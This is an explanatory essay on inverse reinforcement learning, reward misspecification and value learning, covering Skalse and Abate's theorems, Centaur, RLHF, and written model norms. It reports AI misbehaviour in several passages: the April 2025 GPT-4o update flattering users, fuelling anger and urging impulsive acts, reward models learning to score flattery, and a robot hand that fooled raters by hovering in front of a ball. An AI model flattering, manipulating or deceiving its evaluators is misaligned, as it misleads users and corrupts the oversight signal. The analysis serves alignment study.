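For the result about best policies under Boltzmann rationality, it is both necessary and sufficient that no inferior action is as likely as the best one, provided every action has some chance of occurring. Within that limit, a person's consistency can vary between situations and their mistakes can take any form. The guarantee fails if a systematic error breaks the condition for some reward function, as the pull of −2 does in the woman's choice between foods. "Best" here means best if the person also acts optimally afterwards, so someone who avoids a shop because they know they would give in there may already violate the condition.

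This explains why noisy rationality has worked well in many applications even though nobody believes it is literally true. The model helps little with the smoker or the doughnut eater, however, because the theorem does not cover people whose most frequent choice is a mistake.

### Small errors in discounting and in beliefs about the world

None of the three rules guarantees that the observer will identify the best policies if the observer is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes or about the discount factor, which is the weight a person gives to a reward one step later. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct answer, but left the question for later work. Their next paper proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee this.

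This required a measure of distance between reward functions. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading, because doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing any preference, and a set of tiny rewards is numerically close to its own negative, which reverses every preference. Skalse and Abate used a measure that first removes all differences that do not affect the ranking of policies. A distance of 0 means two reward functions rank policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated. Skalse and Abate proved that in any environment where actions make a difference, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can leave the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one.

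For example, suppose an observer believes that the woman's discount factor is 0.91, but it is really 0.90. Suppose the observer also adds a "loan" to her true reward function: a gain of 910 for entering the doughnut shop and a loss of 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.91, the later loss is worth 0.91 × 1,000 = 910 now, so the two changes cancel. The observer's model predicts the same behaviour with or without the loan, so her behaviour gives the observer no reason to leave it out. With her real discount factor, the loss is worth only 900, so the loan adds 10 to the value of entering the shop. If a doughnut was worth 6 to her and a salad 10, an assistant that plans with this reward function and her real discount factor would value the doughnut at 16 and choose it over the salad. A larger loan would make the error larger, without limit.

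A similar trick works with beliefs about the world. If the observer thinks the shop is open 90 per cent of the time, adding 100 to the value of a visit when it is open and subtracting 900 when it is shut leaves the average value unchanged. If the shop is really open 91 per cent of the time, each visit gains an average of 91 − 81 = 10. Psychologists' and economists' estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely, so errors much larger than one percentage point are likely.

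These are worst cases, and it would be strange for anyone's values to include the loan. An observer who refused to consider rewards as large as 1,000 would rule it out. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the set of reward functions may avoid some of their negative results. They also describe a more probabilistic version of the analysis, in which the true reward function probably belongs to a limited set, such as the simple ones, and the learning algorithm searches only that set. A guarantee for the set then makes a good inference probable. It is difficult, though, to choose a set that excludes the loans and still contains what the person wants.

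Skalse and Abate also proved that, for any rule under which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, a tiny change in the observed policy can turn the inferred reward function into nearly its opposite. They acknowledge in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the proof concerns reward functions very close to zero, which real people are unlikely to have. Someone who chooses the salad 50.1 per cent of the time may appear to choose it 49.9 per cent of the time, which reverses the inferred preference, but this person hardly cares which lunch they get. The measure of distance between reward functions doesn't account for the strength of the preference, so it counts this mistake as a complete reversal.

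Even with a correct model of the person, the remaining ambiguity about the reward function is harmless under all three rules only while the AI uses that function in the environment where it learned it. If the dynamics or the discount factor change, there is no general guarantee that the ambiguity stays harmless. This result is more worrying for ambitious value learning, because an AI that reshapes the world on people's behalf is certain to change the dynamics.

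### Tests with simulated and real people

Experiments in small tasks have been more encouraging. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared an observer who knew what type of irrationality a simulated person had with one who always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming the wrong type made inferences about the person's rewards less accurate, and this effect was far larger than the differences between types of irrationality. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they cannot see the larger one further off. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one.

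Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether improving the model of the human steadily improves the inferred reward. They showed that for any task with continuous actions and any data set, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong. They thought this unlikely in practice, because the person differs from the observer's model only at the precise actions in the data, which almost never happens by accident.

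Their good news is a bound. Write θ* for the true parameters of the reward function and θ̃ for the inferred ones. Under certain conditions,

expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the observer's model predicts the person's choices when it is given the true reward function. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems where the condition fails.

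The lunch example satisfies the theorem's condition if the salad's advantage must lie between −1 and +1. It shows that a linear bound is useful for small errors but does not make large ones safe. With a pull of −0.2, D is about 0.004, and the squared error is 0.04, against a bound of about 0.05. A wrong sign would require a squared error above 1, so the theorem guarantees the right sign. With a pull of −2, D is about 0.46 and the bound is about 20. The squared error cannot exceed 4 on this range, so the bound excludes nothing, and the observer does get the sign wrong.

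Hong and colleagues also derived upper limits on D for particular biases, but these can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit is 50. The case for optimism therefore rests mostly on their experiments.

In three small grids, simulated people could head for a goal or settle for a smaller reward on the way, and the observer had to infer the reward for reaching the goal. The simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too little about the future. In the video game Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer where the landing pad was from simulated pilots who misjudged the power they needed or had not finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

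They then recruited ten people to play Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the observer's model changed in steps from a nearly optimal pilot toward the imitation policy, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate.

This is good evidence that partial progress on a bias model can be useful. It is weaker evidence that such progress would help to infer human values, because the observer had to find only one number, such as the position of a landing pad. The experimenters also already had a policy that imitated the players, so they could move the model towards the correct answer. Someone who models temptation has no such target and could make the model more detailed but less accurate.

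### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Under Hong and colleagues' assumptions, a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect, but under Skalse and Abate's it can ruin the inference. Both results can be true because the two analyses let the observer consider different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that an observer with the right model of the person would find a single reward function that fits the data best. If the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, for example, the observer cannot add a loan to the reward function. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including those with loans, and many of these fit the data equally well.

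*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the assumption of a single best answer is false in most real cases, that log-concavity is an obscure condition, and that Hong and colleagues measure distance in a way that can miss a reversal of preferences. These are fair criticisms of the bound as a general guarantee, but Hong and colleagues' assumptions may be the more realistic ones for a narrow task with a few unknown quantities. A utility function for the whole future has far more unknowns, so Skalse and Abate's results are the better guide to ambitious value learning.

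Work published in 2025 has improved the estimation of rewards without removing this dependence on a model of the person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives error bounds for limited data, assuming that people follow a standard noisy model. If they don't, the method's answer is still well defined, but it may not be the reward they are pursuing. *Supervised Reward Inference* develops an idea that Shah and colleagues had tried, which is to collect behaviour on tasks where researchers know the rewards. It trains a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without first fitting a model of the planner. The system can pick up biases that nobody has named, provided that people make the same kinds of mistakes on the tasks with known rewards as on others.

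*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the study of ambiguity from an agent's rewards to its beliefs about the world, and examines which actions remain possible when an observer is unsure of those beliefs. This matters for value learning because someone may walk to a closed café without knowing it is closed, so uncertainty about what people believe adds to uncertainty about what they want.

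### The true reward function that the theorems assume

All of these results measure error as distance from what the person really wants. Skalse and Abate said in 2022 that they assume "a true underlying reward function" and called the assumption reasonable. It is reasonable in the experiments, where the researchers wrote the reward function or placed the landing pad themselves. For people outside the laboratory, it assumes an answer to the question Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

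The woman who chooses the salad 27 per cent of the time may value it at 1 more than the doughnut but feel a temptation of −2, or she may value it at 1 less and feel no temptation. An observer who ignores temptation will infer the second case, and will be wrong by 2 if the first is true. No theorem about sensitivity can show which case is true, because each takes the true reward function as given.

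Researchers can still use the theorems to answer conditional questions. They could take each plausible account of what she wants, assume it is true and calculate how badly a proposed assistant would do. Reminding her that the salad bar closes early helps a great deal if she wants salad and bothers her very little if she doesn't, so an assistant could do this without knowing which is true. Cancelling her order at the doughnut shop would help if she wants salad but intrude if she wants the doughnut, so it matters which account is right.

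The reader who proposed the scoring rule saw part of this. They told Armstrong that no decomposition of a person is the true one, that some are useful, and that usefulness has to be measured somehow. They concluded that it was worth trying something rough to see whether it works. But people can judge whether it works only if they have already decided what would count as working. Armstrong meant U_H to supply such a standard, so anyone who accepts an approximation still has to choose the assumptions, which Armstrong wanted to do openly.

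## What language models have changed since 2022

Shah and Armstrong formed their positions before language models, programs trained to predict text, became good enough for general use. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have used these models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, and companies have trained them on people's ratings of the models' answers. Some people also think the models have already learned ordinary human values, so there may be less need to infer those values from behaviour.

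### Predicting choices with Centaur

Christiano's thought experiment gave the observer a complete table of a person's behaviour, because he expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took a large step towards such a table. Their dataset, Psych-101, draws on 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The experiments cover gambling, memory, learning and planning, and include choices between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, the kind that hyperbolic discounting describes. The researchers turned each experiment into text and created Centaur by training Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each participant's next response.

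In the main test, Centaur was trained on 90 per cent of the participants and predicted the choices of the rest. In all but one experiment, it did better than the specialised models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks. On average (a geometric mean), it gave the choice that a participant actually made a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. It also predicted better than Llama in experiments outside its training data, including a gambling task with a new number of options and a test of logical reasoning.

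A model can predict a person's next choice well without behaving like a person when it makes the choices itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a player choosing between two slot machines. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and halfway through the game these rates swap. A model that always predicts the player will repeat their last choice is right on nearly every turn, but if it plays the game itself, it never switches machines. Centaur had a milder form of this fault. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played the game itself, it responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it did not switch at all.

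Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone. In one gambling task it earned about as many points as people did, 54.1 against 52.8. Namazova and colleagues found that, despite the similar scores, Centaur missed the effect the task was designed to measure, which is that people explore more when they have more turns left.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur uses the instructions that participants received. They chose the four tasks on which it had performed best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur predicted less well than before, but still better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the sequence of past responses, it still beat the specialised models on two tasks. They concluded that it relies on superficial statistical patterns, such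 as how often people repeat a response.

### Why better prediction does not identify the mistakes

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a contribution to psychology, so its implications for value learning have to be inferred. The instructions in an experiment usually tell participants what to aim for, such as winning as many points as possible. If a model can predict much of their behaviour without those instructions, its accuracy is poor evidence that it represents their goals. A similar model trained on office lunches might predict the woman's plan to have a salad, her stop at the doughnut shop and even what she says afterwards, without containing anything that marks the doughnut as a mistake.

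The specialised models that Centaur outperformed do have such a division. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of learning from rewards, a person keeps an estimate V of each option's worth. After receiving a reward r, they change V by α(r − V), where α here is the speed of learning. They then choose with Boltzmann noise. A reader can see which part of the model stands for worth and which for error, although a psychologist chose those labels. Centaur predicts better, but its extra parameters have no such labels. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar complaint from psychology, describing Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

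Centaur can still help researchers write better bias models. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, proposed that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule did. In all the cases where Centaur succeeded and the rule failed, the researchers found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which fitted the data as well as Centaur and was easy to understand.

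This method could fill some of the gaps in hand-written models of human choice, whose incompleteness was one of Shah's worries. In the product experiment, a researcher can identify which choices were mistakes because the task has a stated aim and the experts have known reliabilities. Shah and colleagues had the same advantage when they trained their planner on tasks with known rewards. Nobody has set the woman an aim for her lunch, so a researcher with a better account of how she chooses would still have to judge which parts of the process are errors.

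Researchers are now using Centaur in place of human participants. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it to simulate 25 participants per experiment, and tested theories on fifty experiments with Centaur and ten with real people. According to the paper's subtitle, theories from simulated data can generalise to humans. If so, psychologists may soon have good models of many more biases.

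### Ratings and the noisy rater

Companies do not usually infer what people want from their daily lives. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a language model writes two answers to a question and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

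P(the rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the score. This is noisy rationality with two options and α = 1. The formula has no term for an error that most raters make in the same direction, so it counts such an error as part of what they prefer.

Suppose each unit of flattery makes an answer worse by 1 but adds 1.5 to how good it seems to raters. Raters will then prefer a flattering answer to a candid one 62 per cent of the time, and the reward model will learn to add 0.5 per unit of flattery. Training the language model to produce high-scoring answers makes the problem worse. If raters saw at most one unit of flattery per answer and the language model learns to produce four, the reward model may score those answers 2 points higher when they are really 4 points worse.

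The numbers depend on the assumption that raters are wrong to like flattery. Someone who thinks people simply enjoy praise could give flattery a value of +0.5, assume no bias, and account for every rating equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity, and it is now present in the data that developers use to train their products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, four days after starting the release.

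OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. However, users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

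Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations found no serious problem, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

OpenAI does not connect the episode to the debate over value learning, but its decision resembles the choice between readings of the woman's doughnut. Users may have approved of agreeable answers because they valued them, or because they were tempted into approving of something that served them badly. OpenAI could not have learned which was true by collecting more approval. It based its decision on its testers' judgement, users' welfare and its own published principles, which discourage sycophancy.

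The case is weaker evidence about the Bradley–Terry model in particular. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and did not publish the formula that turned button presses into rewards. Other kinds of feedback might also have exposed the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes its first statement, in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who likes flattery today may be tired of it next month. But a company that gives more weight to next month's opinion assumes that later opinions are the better guide, as Christiano did when he proposed relying on people's considered verdicts.

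Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release. These measures should catch the same bias if it returns, but they don't help much with a bias that nobody has identified. According to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, thought it risky to use thumbs-up data at all because he did not think people understood all the ways it could go wrong.

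### Modelling what raters believe

Some rating errors come from false beliefs about what the AI did, and these may be easier to correct. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it from the camera's angle, and the raters approved. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling what the rater believed. If developers know that the rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can credit the approval to grasping instead of to hovering in front.

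In their theory, a person judges an event by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Each feature ω has a value R(ω) for the person. An event ξ has the feature to a degree λ(ξ, ω), and a rater who receives an observation o believes the feature is present to a degree ε(o, ω). The true value of the event and the rater's score are then

G(ξ) = the sum over ω of λ(ξ, ω) × R(ω),

score(o) = the sum over ω of ε(o, ω) × R(ω).

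The developers know λ, ε and the scores, and must infer R. Suppose the only features are grasping the ball, which is worth 5 to the rater, and breaking a vase, which is worth −3. In one video the rater believes that the hand grasped the ball and broke nothing, and gives a score of 5. The developers can infer the value of grasping, even if the hand never touched the ball, but the value of breaking the vase could still be anything. In another video the rater believes that the hand grasped the ball and broke the vase, and gives a score of 2, so the developers can infer that breaking the vase is worth −3. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the observations, added and subtracted in suitable proportions, can reproduce the features of every possible event.

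In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the belief function ε is part of the planner, and Lang and Forré can recover the values because they assume they know ε. They also assume that the score follows from the rater's beliefs and values with no other error. A rater who knows that an answer is flattering and gives it a high score anyway would appear to value flattery. The method therefore suits mistakes caused by false beliefs, like walking to a closed café, better than lapses of self-control, like giving in to a doughnut.

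Lang and Forré discuss a version of the circularity that troubled Christiano. A belief model could have a single feature, "goodness", with λ measuring how good each event is and ε how good the rater believes it to be. This model always fits, but anyone who knew it would already know the values they were trying to infer. The approach is useful only if the belief model is easier to find than the values, which Lang and Forré call a philosophical assumption.

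The paper acknowledges that nobody can list all the features a real person uses. It shows that a substitute model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true belief model allows, and if its own ambiguity disappears. It suggests building one from the internal representations of a large language model, which may already include most of the concepts people use. A more flexible model is more likely to contain the true one but tends to leave more ambiguity. In the paper's example of a hand and a button on a small grid, a model that permits any reward for pressing at any position leaves the values ambiguous. The ambiguity disappears once the model includes the assumption that the rater does not care which way round the scene is. That seems a safe assumption about buttons, but the researcher has to supply it. The proposal for language models is preliminary,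 and the paper contains theory but no experiments.

### Whether language models already know human values

Matthew Barnett's 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* concerns a long-standing argument about AI risk, made by writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that human values are complex and hard to specify. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, released that year, seemed to follow directions and respect moral constraints fairly well. He argued that people can now use a language model as a function that judges outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would, and that MIRI had expected such a function to be much harder to obtain. He did not claim that MIRI had thought AI would never understand human values.

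Barnett separated the question of whether an AI can describe human values from the question of whether it would care about them. One reader described the change as one of timing. In about 2007, people thought a superintelligence could work out human values, but that by the time one existed, it would be too late to use the answer. A language model can give an approximate answer while people are still in control.

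Barnett was writing about MIRI, but his point also bears on Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that the assumptions people use to interpret one another's behaviour are hard to write down. Books and websites contain many remarks like those about Alice's walk, and a model trained on them can learn which behaviour people usually call a lapse. This weakens the claim that the assumptions are hard to give to a machine, but anyone who relies on the model still assumes that the judgements in its training text are right.

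Critics replied that a function can match ordinary judgements and still be unsafe to maximise. One reader argued that designers have to specify a goal more exactly the more powerful the optimiser is, and that the values people can consciously express would be too rough a guide for a system far more powerful than humans. Ordinary judgements are most reliable about ordinary outcomes, but a strong optimiser looks for unusual ones. Thumbs-up data often helped identify what was wrong with ChatGPT's answers, but it contributed to a worse model once OpenAI trained on it. People noticed this mild failure within days, but the same problem could be much harder to spot in plans that no human can evaluate.

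Barnett and these critics can both be right. A rough sense of human values can help an assistant avoid obviously bad lunches, or ask before doing something drastic. But good answers to everyday moral questions, from GPT-4 or a later model, don't show that a far more capable system could safely maximise the function behind those answers.

### Writing the norms down

Developers also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI considers whether answers follow the Model Spec, among other factors, when it chooses reward signals, and expert testers use the document to judge new models. The GPT-4o update shows that this does not guarantee good behaviour, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update. The company concluded that it needs strong tests to back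 up its stated goals. Still, the Model Spec gave OpenAI a standard for counting an answer as a failure even when users liked it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a philosophical case for relying on norms. It argues that expected utility theory does not show which preferences are acceptable, and that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. It also argues that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. A company that writes its own document of standards has adopted only part of this proposal.

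The proposal also changes what a rating means. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains, raters who compare two answers are judging which one better meets certain criteria, and aren't necessarily revealing what they or the users want. If the developers wrote those criteria, they can check for systematic errors by giving raters pairs in which one answer clearly meets the criteria better. The developers don't need to discover anyone's true reward function, but they do need to defend the criteria.

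A norm for assistants can settle many cases without settling what a person really values. Under such a norm, the assistant might answer the woman truthfully, remind her when the salad bar closes if she has asked for reminders, and place the order she gives. But suppose she tells the assistant in the morning not to let her buy a doughnut, then orders one at noon. To specify which instruction takes priority, the people who write the norm must decide whether to trust her plan or her later choice. A researcher who builds a bias model faces the same question, but the people who write the norm can put their answer where she can read it, disagree with it and perhaps choose another setting.

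Norms written for present circumstances can also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* criticises training on ratings because the signal is fixed when developers collect the data, while users and the world keep changing. Developers can revise a written document more easily than they can collect millions of new ratings, but someone has to notice that the document needs revising. A document written today is unlikely to contain a good rule for Shah's example of people who copy themselves to win elections.
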